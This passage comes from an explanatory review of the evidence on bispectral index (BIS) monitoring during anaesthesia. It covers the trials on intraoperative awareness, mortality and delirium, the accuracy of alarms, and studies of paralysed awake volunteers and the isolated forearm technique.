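In the three trials of high-risk patients, awareness rates were similar across the index groups, at 0.16% to 0.24%. Rates in the comparison groups varied more, from 0.89% under routine care to 0.07% with a gas alarm. The index seems to have done better than routine care but not better than the alarm because the alarm prevented awareness much more effectively than routine care did. The results can be explained without supposing that the index worked in Australia but not in St Louis. This comparison between trials is not randomised, and the patients, hospitals and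 interviews all differed. The unplanned Michigan comparison is useful here because it comes from a single set of hospitals and supports the same explanation.

The gas doses may explain why the alarm did so well. In B-Aware, the median concentration under routine care was 0.61 MAC, so more than half of the patients who received gas had an average below the 0.7 MAC at which the later alarms sounded. In B-Unaware, the average was about 0.8 MAC in both groups. The figures are not strictly comparable, because about a third of the B-Aware patients also received nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic that the 0.61 MAC may not include. Still, an alarm at 0.7 MAC would have prompted many of the anaesthetists in B-Aware to give more gas.

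The B-Aware patients whose anaesthetists could see the index received even less gas, and only two of them were aware. The two methods therefore seem to protect patients differently. A gas alarm keeps nearly everyone above a standard dose, whereas the index lets the anaesthetist give less to patients whose EEG suggests they need less. The lower dose is fine as long as the index is right about those patients.

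*Bispectral Index versus Minimum Alveolar Concentration for Prevention of Intraoperative Awareness* (2012), an editorial by Memtsoudis and Liu published with the Michigan results, discusses another possibility that the Michigan investigators had raised. The useful part of both protocols may have been the automatic alert, which draws the anaesthetist's attention whatever measurement triggers it. This could explain why two very different measurements gave such similar results in Michigan. It fits B-Aware less well, because the alarm there was usually off, although having to write down the index every few minutes may have similarly kept anaesthetists' attention on it.

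Intravenous anaesthesia has no equivalent of the gas alarm, so the index can only be compared with routine care. The index did better in Zhang's trial, and B-Aware partly supports this result, since 43% of its patients received intravenous anaesthesia.

No trial has yet separated the effect of the type of anaesthetic from the effect of what the index was compared with. Some reviewers have nevertheless read the same results as showing that the index works with intravenous drugs and not with gas. *BIS Monitoring on Intraoperative Awareness* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2018) pooled the five trials and found no significant effect overall. Split by type of anaesthetic, the odds ratio was 0.20 for intravenous anaesthesia (80% lower odds of awareness with the index) and 1.13 for gas, where 1 would mean no difference. But the "intravenous" result matches the combined figures for Zhang's trial and B-Aware,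 and more than half of the B-Aware patients did not have total intravenous anaesthesia. Those two trials both compared the index with routine care, while the three "gas" trials all compared it with an alarm on anaesthetic concentration. The index may therefore well help during gas anaesthesia in a hospital that sets no gas alarms.

### The maker's objections to B-Unaware

Aspect disputed the St Louis result as soon as it appeared. Its medical director, Scott Kelley, argued in *Anesthesia awareness*, a report in the medical-device newsletter The Gray Sheet, that the comparison group had not received standard care. The protocol specified how much gas anaesthetists should use, and an alarm sounded if they used less. "This is not how anesthesia professionals routinely practice," Kelley said, and he expected little awareness under any protocol that supplied plenty of gas.

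The published doses allow a partial test of this. If the gas group had avoided awareness only because the protocol raised its dose, it should have received more gas than the BIS group, but the averages were nearly the same (0.82 MAC and 0.81 MAC, respectively). But both groups received high doses compared with routine care in B-Aware. Kelley was therefore right that B-Unaware did not test the index against ordinary practice, and its result does not contradict B-Aware.

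But the same figures weaken the case for the monitor. Patients in the BIS group had as much gas as patients protected by a gas alarm, so the gas may explain their low rate of awareness. Aspect Medical Systems pointed out in a statement that the rate in the trial was 80% below the expected rate for such patients, but that was equally true of the group whose anaesthetists never saw the index. If a gas alarm can reduce awareness that much, a hospital can switch one on without buying a BIS monitor.

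Aspect's statistical objection was stronger. In a letter to the journal, also titled *Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index*, Kelley, Manberg and Sigl (2008) calculated that the trial had an 80% chance of missing a 50% difference between the two methods. The investigators had acknowledged that 2,000 patients might be too few to reveal small differences. BAG-RECALL later enrolled the larger number of patients needed, and more of them were aware with the index than without it.

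### Cochrane's estimates

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined these and many smaller trials in its 2019 review, *Bispectral index (BIS) for improving intraoperative awareness and early postoperative recovery*. The review covers 52 studies with 41,331 participants and analyses the two comparators separately.

The review estimates that guiding anaesthesia by the index instead of clinical signs reduces awareness from nine cases per 1,000 patients to three (odds ratio 0.36, confidence interval 0.21 to 0.60; 27 studies, 9,765 participants). It finds about one case per 1,000 whether anaesthesia is guided by the index or by ETAC (odds ratio 1.13, confidence interval 0.56 to 2.26; five studies, 26,572 participants). Even with that many participants, the second interval is consistent with the index nearly halving the odds of awareness or more than doubling them.

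The reviewers rated the certainty of both estimates as low. Awareness is so rare that only five of the 27 studies in the first comparison recorded any cases, so that estimate depends on very few patients. The studies also defined awareness differently and asked about it at different times and with different questions, some probably more searching than others. The anaesthetists always knew whether they had a BIS monitor. Those without one, knowing that the patient was in a trial about awareness, may have given more anaesthetic than usual. Myles and colleagues suspected this in B-Aware, where the routine-care group received more midazolam, a drug that impairs memory. If so, the trial would have understated the monitor's benefit. If anaesthetists took more care because they had a monitor, a trial would instead have overstated the benefit. The reviewers could not tell how these influences had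 changed practice.

Guiding anaesthesia by the index also speeds up recovery a little. Patients opened their eyes 1.8 minutes sooner and left the recovery room about seven minutes sooner than patients whose anaesthetists relied on clinical signs. Cochrane rated this evidence as low-certainty too.

A later trial was too small to improve on these estimates. *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention* (Kumar, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) compared BIS with clinical signs in 200 patients having planned surgery in India. No one in either group was aware. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the index did not reduce awareness, but zero cases among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of 3%, far above any plausible figure for routine surgery. They knew the trial was too small to detect a difference in awareness. They calculated that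 detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.02% would take 45,000 patients per group (the standard formula gives nearer 7,000), and chose the group size to detect a difference in gas use instead. Patients in the BIS group did receive about a quarter less sevoflurane, and their breathing tubes were removed three minutes earlier.

### Low readings and death

Using less anaesthetic would matter much more if deep anaesthesia caused deaths. In 2005 Monk and colleagues, in *Anesthetic Management and One-Year Mortality After Noncardiac Surgery*, followed 1,064 patients and found that each additional hour with a BIS below 45 was associated with a 24% higher risk of dying within a year. In the BAG-RECALL protocol, Avidan and colleagues acknowledged that B-Unaware patients who spent longer below 45 were also more likely to die, but that those whose anaesthetists followed the BIS protocol did not die less often.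 B-Aware found no difference either, with 51 deaths within 30 days in the BIS group and 50 in the routine-care group.

These last two comparisons are poor tests of whether lighter anaesthesia saves lives, because in both trials the index hardly changed the dose of gas. But there is good reason to doubt the association itself, because a reading depends on more than the dose. Frail and very ill patients can have a low index on a dose that leaves a healthier patient at 50, and they are also more likely to die whatever the anaesthetist does.

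Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients are frail, that 20% of them die within a year, compared with 5% of the other 800, and that the depth of anaesthesia has no effect on survival. On the same dose, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others have low readings. Of the 280 patients with low readings, 32 die, or 11.4%. Of the remaining 720, 48 die, or 6.7%. The death rate is therefore about 70% higher among patients with low readings, but giving them less drug to bring their readings up to 50 would prevent none of the 80 deaths.

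Researchers try to remove this bias by adjusting for age and known illnesses, but they can adjust only for what someone has recorded. The difficulty is clearest in the "triple low", a combination of low blood pressure, low BIS and low gas concentration that also predicts death. A low BIS on a small dose suggests an unusually sensitive brain. In a published letter, Simon, an anaesthetist in California, pointed out that no one can correct the low concentration and the low BIS together, because giving more gas would lower the BIS further. The triple-low investigators replied that they had reported only associations and had disclosed Aspect's funding and its employees' part in the analysis. Sessler and colleagues later tested the idea by sending anaesthetists alerts in a random half of cases, and found that the alerts did not reduce mortality (*Triple-low Alerts Do Not Reduce Mortality*, 2019).

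*Anaesthetic depth and complications after major surgery* (Short et al., 2019) reports the Balanced Anaesthesia trial, which tested the effect of depth directly. The trial randomised 6,644 patients aged 60 or over, who had significant illness and were having major surgery, to a BIS target of 50 (lighter) or 35 (deeper). Every anaesthetist had a monitor, so the trial compared two depths of anaesthesia and did not test the benefit of having a monitor. The lighter group received about 30% less anaesthetic gas. Within a year, 6.5% of the lighter group and 7.2% of the deeper group had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.07.

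Lighter anaesthesia might therefore reduce the death rate by as much as 27% or raise it by as much as 7%. The median index was about 47 in one group and 39 in the other, a gap of eight points instead of the planned fifteen, because anaesthetists were reluctant or unable to stay on target. A modest benefit remains possible, but anyone who took the earlier association to be causal would have expected a clearer result from such a large trial.

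### Delirium

Delirium, or acute confusion, is common in older people in the days after major surgery. It seemed a more promising target than death because patients whose EEG shows long stretches of burst suppression develop it more often. The same objection applies, though, since a vulnerable brain may be more prone to both burst suppression and delirium.

In the ENGAGES trial (2019), Wildes and colleagues randomised 1,232 patients aged 60 or over at the St Louis hospital. For one group, anaesthetists watched the EEG and the index and reduced the dose to avoid suppression, while for the other they gave usual care without seeing either. Guidance shortened the median time in suppression from 13 minutes to 7 and lowered the median gas concentration from 0.80 to 0.69 MAC. Delirium was no less common with guidance, occurring in 26% of the guided group and 23% of the usual-care group.

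ENGAGES recorded 4 deaths within 30 days in the guided group and 19 in the other group. This is weak evidence for lighter anaesthesia, because the trial was not designed to test deaths, and with so few of them the size of the effect is very uncertain. The Balanced trial, which had more than five times as many patients and a larger difference in dose between its groups, found no comparable difference in deaths over a year.

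ENGAGES-Canada tested again whether guidance reduces delirium, this time in heart surgery. Deschamps and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,140 patients at four hospitals, and guidance again reduced both the anaesthetic dose and the time in suppression. Delirium affected 102 of 562 patients in the guided group and 103 of 569 in the usual-care group, or 18% of each.

A substudy of the Balanced trial found the opposite. In *Anaesthetic depth and delirium after major surgery*, Evered and colleagues (2021) studied 515 patients and reported delirium in 19% of those with a BIS target of 50 and 28% of those with a target of 35. The odds of delirium were 42% lower in the group given lighter anaesthesia (confidence interval 12% to 62%).

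The substudy is much smaller than the two ENGAGES trials together, and chance may have exaggerated its result. It also made a different comparison, because its deeper group was deliberately kept below the usual target range of 40 to 60, whereas the ENGAGES anaesthetists were trying to improve on ordinary care. In the main Balanced trial, the two groups' gas concentrations differed by 0.26 MAC, about twice the difference in either ENGAGES trial. Holding an older patient near 35 for a whole operation may well cause delirium that a target of 50 would avoid. Patients whose anaesthetists already give less anaesthetic than that requires have less to gain from the index.

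## Missed cases and false alarms in the trial records

The trials compared groups of patients, but their recordings also let researchers check the index readings of each patient who turned out to have been aware. Researchers can then treat the index as a diagnostic test. A reading above 60 is a positive result, and what the patient later remembers shows whether it was correct.

### Readings in patients who were aware

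Two patients in B-Aware's BIS group were aware during anaesthesia. One was a 64-year-old man whose surgeon was examining his throat and airways with rigid instruments. He remembered cold metal in his mouth and trying to shout. His BIS reading was between 79 and 82 at the time, far above the target range. The investigators did not count this as a failure of the monitor, because the anaesthetist should have had the procedure stopped until the patient was more deeply anaesthetised. They suggested setting alarm limits routinely.

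The other patient, a 64-year-old woman having coronary artery surgery, heard voices, the saw that opened her breastbone, and someone asking whether she had received enough anaesthetic. Her index was between 55 and 59, so an alarm set at 60 would not have sounded.

Her index spent nine minutes above 60 at some point in the operation, so scoring by patient counts her case as detected. Scoring by moment counts it as missed, because the index was on target while she was conscious. Scoring by patient makes the monitor look better, but an anaesthetist needs the alarm to sound during the episode or just before it.

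B-Unaware had four definite cases of awareness, and *Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index* reported that awareness occurred even when the index and the gas concentration were within their target ranges. According to slides about the trial from SFAI, the Swedish society for anaesthesia and intensive care, the index was above 60 in one of the four cases, and the gas concentration was below 0.7 MAC in three. Only two of the four patients were in the BIS group, so at least one of the three low concentrations occurred in the group that had an alarm at 0.7 MAC.

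The gas reading did less well in BAG-RECALL. Five of the nine patients with definite awareness had neither an index above 60 nor a concentration below 0.7 MAC, so the index rose above 60 in at most four of the nine.

Across the three trials, the index rose above 60 in at most 7 of 15 aware patients, a sensitivity of 47% or less. With so few cases, the confidence interval for a sensitivity of 47% is 21% to 73%.

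In BAG-RECALL, the median index was 40 in patients with definite or possible awareness and 41 in everyone else. This is weaker evidence against the monitor than it looks, because a median over a whole operation hides short episodes. A patient who spends 175 minutes at 40 and five minutes at 80 has a median of 40. The medians show that the aware patients were not lightly anaesthetised throughout, but they cannot show whether the index rose while those patients were conscious.

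### The search for a better threshold

An alarm threshold of 60 may be too high. After the woman's case, the B-Aware investigators considered whether anaesthetists should keep the index below 55, though they called the idea speculative. In the trial, half of the monitored patients had an index of 55 or more for at least five minutes, so an alarm at 55 would have sounded in at least half of their operations.

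Shanks, Avidan and colleagues (2015), in *Alerting thresholds for the prevention of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall*, searched for a better threshold in the records of the Michigan trial. They used a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. They also calculated Youden's index, which gives each threshold a single score:

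Youden's index = sensitivity − false-positive rate

A perfect threshold scores 1. A threshold that flags aware patients no more often than other patients scores 0.

In the trial records, no threshold worked for the whole population, either for BIS or for anaesthetic concentration. The AUROC was 0.491 for BIS and 0.431 for concentration, where guessing would give 0.5. At an AUROC of about 0.5, sensitivity and the false-positive rate rise roughly together as the threshold moves, so an alarm set to catch 80% of aware patients would also sound for roughly 80% of the others.

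The trial had only 19 definite cases, so these values are imprecise. Shanks and colleagues give a margin of ±0.056 for BIS. If that is one standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.60. The index may have had a slight ability to pick out aware patients in these records, but even the top of the interval is below what would normally count as a good test.

The result for anaesthetic concentration shows the risk of choosing thresholds from old data. The Michigan team set the trial's gas alert at 0.5 MAC because that value had the highest ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate in earlier records. In the trial's own data, no value stood out, including 0.5 MAC. When only a handful of patients are aware, two or three of them may determine which threshold looks best.

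Anaesthetists had reason to expect this, because *Monitoring depth of anaesthesia by EEG* (Whyte and Booker, 2003) had already reported that no single EEG measure has a threshold that marks when all patients may be at risk of awareness. Shanks and colleagues concluded that alerts should be tailored to the individual. That would help if patients lose consciousness at different index values, since a common threshold would then be too high for some and too low for others. But the Michigan analysis did not test individual thresholds, and the failure of a common one is not evidence that they would succeed.

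### How many alarms are true

Even a sensitive alarm will mostly be false if the event is rare. The share of alarms that are true depends on the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the proportion of patients who are aware, here called the base rate:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The top line counts the aware patients who set off the alarm, and the bottom line counts everyone who does.

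B-Aware supplies figures for all three. Its investigators reported that the index stayed below 60 throughout in 650 of 1,227 monitored patients. (The group had 1,225 patients in the main analysis, and 14 of them never had the monitor on, but neither discrepancy changes the result much.) In the other 577, it reached 60 or more at some point. Counted by patient, both aware patients were among the 577, so the sensitivity was 100%. The base rate was 2 in 1,227, or 0.163%. The remaining 575 were false positives among 1,225 patients who were not aware, a rate of 46.9%. The formula gives:

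(1 × 0.00163) ÷ [(1 × 0.00163) + (0.469 × 0.99837)] = 0.0035

About one in 290 of the patients who crossed the alarm threshold was aware during anaesthesia, compared with one in 613 of all patients, so an alarm roughly doubled the estimated risk. When nearly half of all patients set off an alarm, even one that catches every case can only about double that estimate.

Most of these crossings were short. Patients in the BIS group spent an average of 3.6 minutes above 60 in operations that typically lasted about three hours. The monitor's false-positive rate is therefore about 2% if researchers count minutes and 47% if they count patients. The per-patient rate is closer to how often an anaesthetist has to decide whether a patient is waking up.

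A delay would remove many false alarms. An alarm that sounded only after a total of four minutes above 60 would have flagged a quarter of the group, about 300 patients, including both who were aware (their totals were five and nine minutes). About one alarm in 150 would have been true. But a conscious patient might lie paralysed for those four minutes before the alarm sounded, and the man in B-Aware described his whole experience as very brief.

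One in 290 might still be an acceptable rate, because an anaesthetist can check the drug pump, the gas reading and the raw EEG in less than a minute, and awareness can do lasting harm. But someone who has seen several hundred harmless crossings may stop checking. Giving every patient with a crossing more anaesthetic as a precaution would lower their blood pressure and expose hundreds of patients to extra drug for each one who needed it.

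### What a silent monitor is worth

Anaesthetists also draw conclusions when the alarm does not sound. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 high-risk patients are aware, about the rate in the BIS groups of the high-risk trials. The alarm sounds for 9 of those 20, a sensitivity of 45%, and for 20% of the patients who are not aware, a much lower false-positive rate than B-Aware's.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
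|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Not aware | 1,996 | 7,984 | 9,980 |
| Total | 2,005 | 7,995 | 10,000 |

Of the 7,995 patients with no alarm, 11 are aware, or one in 727. Hours without an alarm therefore lower a patient's estimated risk of awareness from 20 per 10,000 (one in 500) to about 14 per 10,000. More than half of all the aware patients are in the group with no alarm.

A manufacturer could truthfully say that when this monitor is silent, the patient is not aware 99.86% of the time. But a monitor that nobody had switched on would also be silent, and it would be right 99.8% of the time. For any rare event, the accuracy of silence is close to 100% whether or not the monitor works. The useful comparison is with the risk beforehand:

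risk after silence ≈ base rate × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

If sensitivity rose to 90% with the same false-positive rate, the risk of awareness when the alarm stayed silent would fall to one in 4,000, and an anaesthetist would have good reason to feel reassured. If the false-positive rate rose instead to B-Aware's 47%, with sensitivity still at 45%, that risk would be one in 482, slightly higher than the starting risk, because the alarm would sound a little less often for aware patients than for everyone else.

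That last combination mixes figures from different trials and patients, so it is not an estimate of how the BIS performs. But it resembles the Michigan result, in which a single set of records gave an AUROC just below 0.5.

### Alarms that prevent the cases they detect

These figures may understate the index's accuracy, because anaesthetists could see it in many of the operations and were supposed to act on it. In Mashour and colleagues' Michigan trial, a computer paged the anaesthetist with each alert. If the anaesthetist then gave more drug and the patient stayed unconscious and remembered nothing, the records would show a false alarm, even though the alert had worked as intended.

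In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, all would become aware if nobody intervened. In 80 of them, the index rises above the alarm threshold of 60 early enough for anaesthetists to act, so its true sensitivity is 80%. The anaesthetists prevent awareness in 60 of those 80. Of the 40 patients who still become aware, 20 set off the alarm and 20 did not, so a researcher would calculate a sensitivity of 50% from their records. If the anaesthetists had prevented awareness in all 80, only the 20 patients the index missed would have become aware, and the calculated sensitivity would be zero even though the alarms had helped prevent 80% of cases.

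The Michigan analysis's AUROC of 0.49 could mean that the index carries almost no information about awareness, or that anaesthetists acted on the index and so removed its association with awareness from the records. The trial's unplanned comparison, in which awareness was less common with BIS alerts than with no alerts, gives some support to the second explanation.

For B-Aware, the group results allow a rough correction. The routine-care group, which was almost the same size, had 11 cases of awareness, compared with two in the BIS group. If the index prevented all nine of the additional cases, and each of those patients had first crossed 60, then 11 of the 577 crossings were true warnings, or about one in 52 instead of one in 290. That makes the monitor look considerably more useful, but even on these generous assumptions, 98% of the patients who crossed 60 would not have been aware even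 without the monitor.

Acting on the index can also make it look more accurate than it is. An anaesthetist who sees it climb to 57 may give more drug before it reaches 60, so fewer patients cross that threshold than if nobody were watching. The false-positive rate in B-Aware, where anaesthetists aimed to keep the index between 40 and 60, is therefore probably lower than it would have been with the screen covered. Some of the patients whose alarm never sounded were safe because the anaesthetist had given more drug in response to an earlier reading.

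Missed cases are more reliable evidence. Giving more anaesthetic can remove a detected case from the records, but it cannot create a case in which the patient was aware and the index never rose. Both thresholds failed for the five BAG-RECALL patients who were aware without either warning. They were five of the nine patients who ended up aware, but may be a much smaller share of all those who would have been aware without any alarm. The rate per operation is more dependable. Five of 5,713 high-risk patients, or about one in 1,140, were aware while both measurements stayed within their permitted ranges. Some of the five might even have been aware because of the monitor, if a low reading led the anaesthetist to reduce the dose.

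Covering the screen avoids most of these distortions, since nobody can respond to an index they cannot see. B-Unaware covered it in the gas group, but only two of those patients were aware. The anaesthetists in that group also had the gas alarm, which would have led them to treat some lightly anaesthetised patients anyway. A randomised comparison of awareness rates avoids the problem altogether, because every case the monitor helps to prevent lowers the rate in the monitored group, but it cannot measure how often a given reading is right.

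The records also rely on patients' memories, a limitation that covering the monitor's screen would not fix. If a patient was conscious for two minutes with an index of 70 and then forgot it, the reading counts as a false alarm even though it was correct. There must also be many real false alarms, since volunteers in *The relationship of bispectral index values to conscious state* had a mean index of 68 while unconscious. To tell the two kinds of alarm apart, researchers have to test for consciousness while the drug is still acting.

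## Experiments that compared the index with signs of consciousness

Whether patients remember their surgery is a poor test of an index that anaesthetists use to judge whether patients are conscious during it. According to a tutorial from the World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists, it usually takes more anaesthetic to make patients unconscious than to stop them forming memories. At doses between the two, a patient can be conscious during surgery and remember nothing afterwards.

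A trial that counts only what patients remember records such a patient as a success. It can also make a drug that blocks memory appear to prevent consciousness. Cochrane's *Methods to prevent people waking during surgery and remembering surgical events* (2016) found less awareness with benzodiazepines, but these sedatives impair memory and may have stopped conscious patients from remembering what happened.

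Some researchers have tested the index against consciousness itself by paralysing volunteers who had received no anaesthetic and were certainly awake. Others have left one hand of an anaesthetised patient free to move and asked the patient to squeeze with it.

### Awake volunteers given muscle relaxants

In 2003, Messner and colleagues reported that three of them had taken succinylcholine, a short-acting muscle relaxant, without any anaesthetic. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* recounts that their BIS fell from 96 or 97 to minimum values between 9 and 64, then recovered as the paralysis wore off. According to the formula Connor later recovered from a BIS monitor, a reading of 9 would mean the EEG was flat 82% of the time, which is hardly credible in someone awake. Messner's group used an early version of the software and kept no raw EEG, so the cause of the reading of 9 remains unclear.

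Schuller and three colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with ten volunteers, two newer versions of BIS and a 22-channel EEG. The volunteers, who all worked in anaesthesia, received succinylcholine and later rocuronium, a longer-acting muscle relaxant. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, an inflated cuff kept the drugs out of one arm so that they could answer questions with hand signals. They were alert, and one said afterwards, "I honestly felt that I was going to die."

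The index dropped to about 80 almost at once and fell sharply again several minutes later. The lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers' readings stayed below 60 for several minutes. Readings returned to their starting level only after the volunteers could move again. Apart from the loss of muscle and eye-movement artefact, the raw EEG did not change.

The medians were less extreme, at 66 with succinylcholine and 73 with rocuronium, so an alarm for readings above 60 would usually have sounded. But an anaesthetist would have seen readings typical of sedation in people who were wide awake. Lying still cannot explain a fall of this size. In *Trance states during a mind–body intervention monitored by BIS*, Zech, Busch and colleagues (2026) took 54 unparalysed volunteers through hypnosis and a guided body exercise, and the average index fell only from about 97 to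 between 85 and 92.

BIS probably fell because it depends partly on power at 30–47 Hz, most of which comes from muscle in an awake person. Lee and colleagues cite an older formula that estimates readings above 60 as 95 plus 20 times the beta ratio. If a relaxant removes 90% of the power at 30–47 Hz, the beta ratio falls by 1 and the index by 20 points, from 97 to 77. That is close to the volunteers' first drop. The second drop may come from the program's rules that use the previous four minutes of EEG.

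Other monitors have the same weakness. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, replayed the 2015 recordings to an Entropy monitor, and State Entropy fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. The monitor also gave slightly different results when they replayed the same EEG. In *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (2025), the same researchers tested the Conox monitor, whose qCON index is meant to show the level of consciousness. qCON fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and 42% of its values during paralysis were below 60. Both studies used EEGs from the same ten volunteers, so they show that different formulas can fail on the same recordings but add no evidence from other people.

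In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures of awareness*, Halder, Juel and colleagues analysed recordings from six other volunteers in three states: awake, awake but paralysed, and paralysed under deep propofol sedation. They trained a classifier to tell the first state from the third, then tested it on all three. One measure they gave it was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is higher when a signal has fewer repeating patterns. With this measure, the classifier separated the two training states almost perfectly, but it labelled every segment from the awake, paralysed volunteers as unaware.

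Researchers commonly validate EEG measures by comparing awake people who can move with unresponsive people who cannot. A measure of muscle activity would also separate these two groups. Halder and colleagues did better with alpha power, the strength of waves at 8–13 Hz, which correctly classified 93% of the awake, paralysed segments. But with only six volunteers, the confidence interval ran from 44% to 97%. Anaesthetics also differ in their effects on alpha waves.

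### How far the volunteer results apply to patients

Studies of three, ten and six volunteers are enough to show that an awake person can have a low index, but not how often a conscious patient would have one. A more serious objection is that these volunteers were given no anaesthetic. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* cites studies by Dahaba, Greif and their colleagues in which the relaxant mivacurium had little or no effect on BIS in people whose BIS was already 40 to 50 on propofol. In Greif's volunteers, however, propofol had already lowered forehead muscle activity from 47 to 27 decibels, so there was little activity left for the relaxant to remove. A relaxant probably lowers the index most in someone close to waking, when the anaesthetist most needs a correct reading.

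The index is still of some use in paralysed patients. In *Changes of BIS and AEPex at the return of consciousness during emergence*, Kang, Scott and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BIS could predict the return of consciousness in completely paralysed patients. B-Aware enrolled only patients who were due to receive a relaxant, and fewer of them were aware when the anaesthetist could see the index. But the volunteer experiments may also have made the index look better than it would in surgery, because the volunteers received no anaesthetic and had a fully awake EEG. A patient who is conscious despite a partial dose may have a slower EEG as well as no muscle activity, which could lower the reading further.

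### The isolated forearm technique

Testing patients during surgery avoids this uncertainty about the drug. The anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique in the 1970s to detect wakefulness during caesarean delivery. It works as follows:

1. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm to a pressure above the systolic blood pressure, which stops blood from reaching the forearm.
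2. The anaesthetist injects the muscle relaxant. It paralyses the rest of the body but cannot reach the forearm and hand.
3. A researcher asks the patient to squeeze their hand, and may ask for a second squeeze if the patient is in pain.
4. The researcher counts a movement that follows the command as a response, and disregards reflexes and random jerks.

The arm can go without blood for only about 20 minutes. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) explains that the anaesthetist can release the cuff once little relaxant remains in the blood. A nerve stimulator then confirms that the hand still works while the rest of the body is paralysed.

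A patient who responds shows what researchers call "connected consciousness". *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* distinguishes consciousness, which is experience of any kind, from connectedness, which is experience of the surroundings, and responsiveness, which is visible behaviour. A dreaming patient is conscious but not connected. A connected patient may still fail to respond, for example if their forearm is too weak. The absence of a response is therefore weaker evidence of unconsciousness than a response is of consciousness.

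### How many patients respond

*Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded at some point. That rate does not apply to ordinary surgery, because the reviewers judged nearly half of the 34 anaesthetic regimens to be light. Most of the studies were also small and of low quality.

Two larger studies tested patients in routine practice, shortly after an anaesthetist inserted the breathing tube. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Sanders and colleagues tested 260 adults at six sites. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of them signalled pain. None of the 253 patients interviewed after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

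The responders had been younger than the other patients, so Lennertz and colleagues studied 338 people aged 18 to 40. Thirty-seven (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that none of the 37 remembered responding, and quoted one of the investigators, Amy Gaskell, who said differences in practice around intubation might explain some of the responses. An injected dose can begin to wear off before enough gas has reached the brain to replace it. In both studies, patients were less likely to respond if the anaesthetist had given them continuous anaesthetic or gas before inserting the tube.

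These rates describe one painful moment of the anaesthetic, so patients may respond less often at other times during an operation. Even so, a rate of 4.6% is at least 23 times the one or two memories per thousand patients that interview studies find. Because responses are more common than memories, trials can study them with fewer patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the response rate from 11% to 5.5%, a trial would need about 390 patients per group, compared with about 23,500 per group to detect a fall in remembered awareness from 0.2% to 0.1%.

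### Index readings when patients responded

The most detailed comparison of BIS with signs of consciousness comes from two studies of women having major gynaecological surgery. Russell (2013), in *The ability of bispectral index to detect intra‐operative wakefulness during isoflurane/air anaesthesia*, adjusted the gas to keep the index between 55 and 60. A companion study, *The ability of bispectral index to detect intra‐operative wakefulness during total intravenous anaesthesia*, used the same target with propofol and an opioid. All the women received a muscle relaxant and heard repeated commands during surgery.

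| | Isoflurane | Propofol |
|---|---|---|
| Women tested | 34 | 22 |
| Women who responded | 11 | 16 |
| Responses | 32 | 80 |
| Responses the index detected | 17 (53%) | 47 (59%) |
| False-positive rate | 31% | 15% |
| Share of positive readings that were correct | 3% | 18% |
| Median index at a response (range) | 60 (36–83) | 61 (37–80) |
| Median index at eye opening (range) | 77 (59–90) | 75 (51–93) |

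The index did better than in the Michigan trial records, where it could not pick out patients who later reported awareness. Youden's index was 0.22 with isoflurane and 0.44 with propofol, so high index readings were more common when the women were responding. But the index missed more than 40% of the responses. Only two women remembered anything of these episodes, and they only vaguely remembered squeezing fingers. A study that relied on interviews would have counted nearly all the correct detections as false alarms.

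Russell's target of just below 60 made the test difficult, because a small fluctuation could carry the index across the threshold and because patients were more lightly anaesthetised than they would have been at a target of 45. When patients responded, the isoflurane concentration was typically about 0.3 MAC, less than half the 0.7 MAC alarm threshold used in B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL. A gas alarm would have sounded during most of those responses, but at such low doses it would also have sounded for much of the time when nobody was responding. The result is still relevant to ordinary practice, because 55 to 60 is within the recommended range.

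The propofol study also fits the volunteer experiments. The estimated propofol concentration in the brain was almost the same when women responded during surgery (2.0 micrograms per millilitre) as when they opened their eyes afterwards (2.1 micrograms per millilitre), but the median index was 14 points lower during surgery. The relaxant could explain much of that difference, because it paralysed the forehead muscles during surgery, and they would have been recovering by the time the women opened their eyes.

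Russell found that when a woman responded more than once, her index varied between responses. This makes the individual alarm thresholds that Shanks and colleagues proposed look less promising, at least if they stay fixed throughout an operation.

Linassi and colleagues found that 53% of patients responded during surgery in studies that used a brain monitor to guide the dose, compared with 26% in studies that did not. This is poor evidence that monitors cause wakefulness, because none of the comparisons between monitored and unmonitored anaesthesia was randomised, and the monitored group included Russell's two studies and one that aimed for a BIS of 60 to 70. But the results do show that patients kept at a chosen reading can still be able to follow commands.

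### Whether a hand squeeze shows consciousness

Pandit argues that the squeeze is harder to interpret than it looks. Patients with an isolated forearm respond to commands but rarely use the free hand to attract attention, even during painful surgery. But in two studies with 300 patients who had received no relaxant, some moved during surgery and none moved when told to, although the anaesthetic was often about as light as in forearm studies. Pandit has called the state in which patients respond only to commands "dysanaesthesia", and doubts that it is ordinary wakefulness.

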